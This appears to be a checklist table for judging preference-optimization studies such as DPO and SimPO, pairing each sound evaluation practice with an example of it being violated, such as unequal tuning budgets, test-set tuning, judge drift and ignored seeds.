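| The claim names the starting model, the data, the baseline and the measure. | SimPO's 72.4% on Gemma 2 appears beside the untrained model's 51.1%, which is easy to mistake for DPO's score. |
| The paper compares the loss with its closest relatives. | The literature overlooked that ORPO and SimPO share length normalization. |
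| All methods use the same starting model, pairs and number of epochs. | Li and colleagues trained for three epochs and their baselines had one. |
| The researchers checked each loss against a hand calculation. | Hugging Face's code summed log-probabilities for IPO where its inventors wanted an average. |
| Beta and gamma suit the formula. | Li ran SimPO with a beta that put its target margin out of reach. |
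| The baseline got as many tuning runs as the new method, and no best value lies at the edge of its range. | Meng and colleagues tried more settings for SimPO than for DPO, and SimPO's best beta later turned out to lie far outside the range. |
| The researchers chose settings without using the test set. | Lahlou and colleagues tuned on the GSM8K test set. |
| Raw win rate, length-controlled win rate and answer length appear together. | In one setup, SimPO tied with DPO on raw win rate and led by 5.5 points after length control. |
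| The same trained models also took a test with checkable answers. | SimPO's best chat run on Llama 3 lost 21 points on GSM8K. |
| All scores come from the same judge version, software and decoding settings. | A change of judge moved one DPO model's MT-Bench score from 7.3 to 5.9. |
| Each method has several seeds, and the seeds really change the data order. | Li's original runs ignored their seeds and gave identical scores. |
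| Significance tests account for every variant tried. | Testing 19 variants that are no better than DPO gives a 62% chance of at least one false alarm. |
| A claim of "no difference" comes with a confidence interval. | Li's five seeds per loss could reliably detect only gains of about 8 points. |
| The result holds for a second kind of starting model. | Liu and colleagues got nearly opposite rankings on Llama 3 Base and Instruct. |
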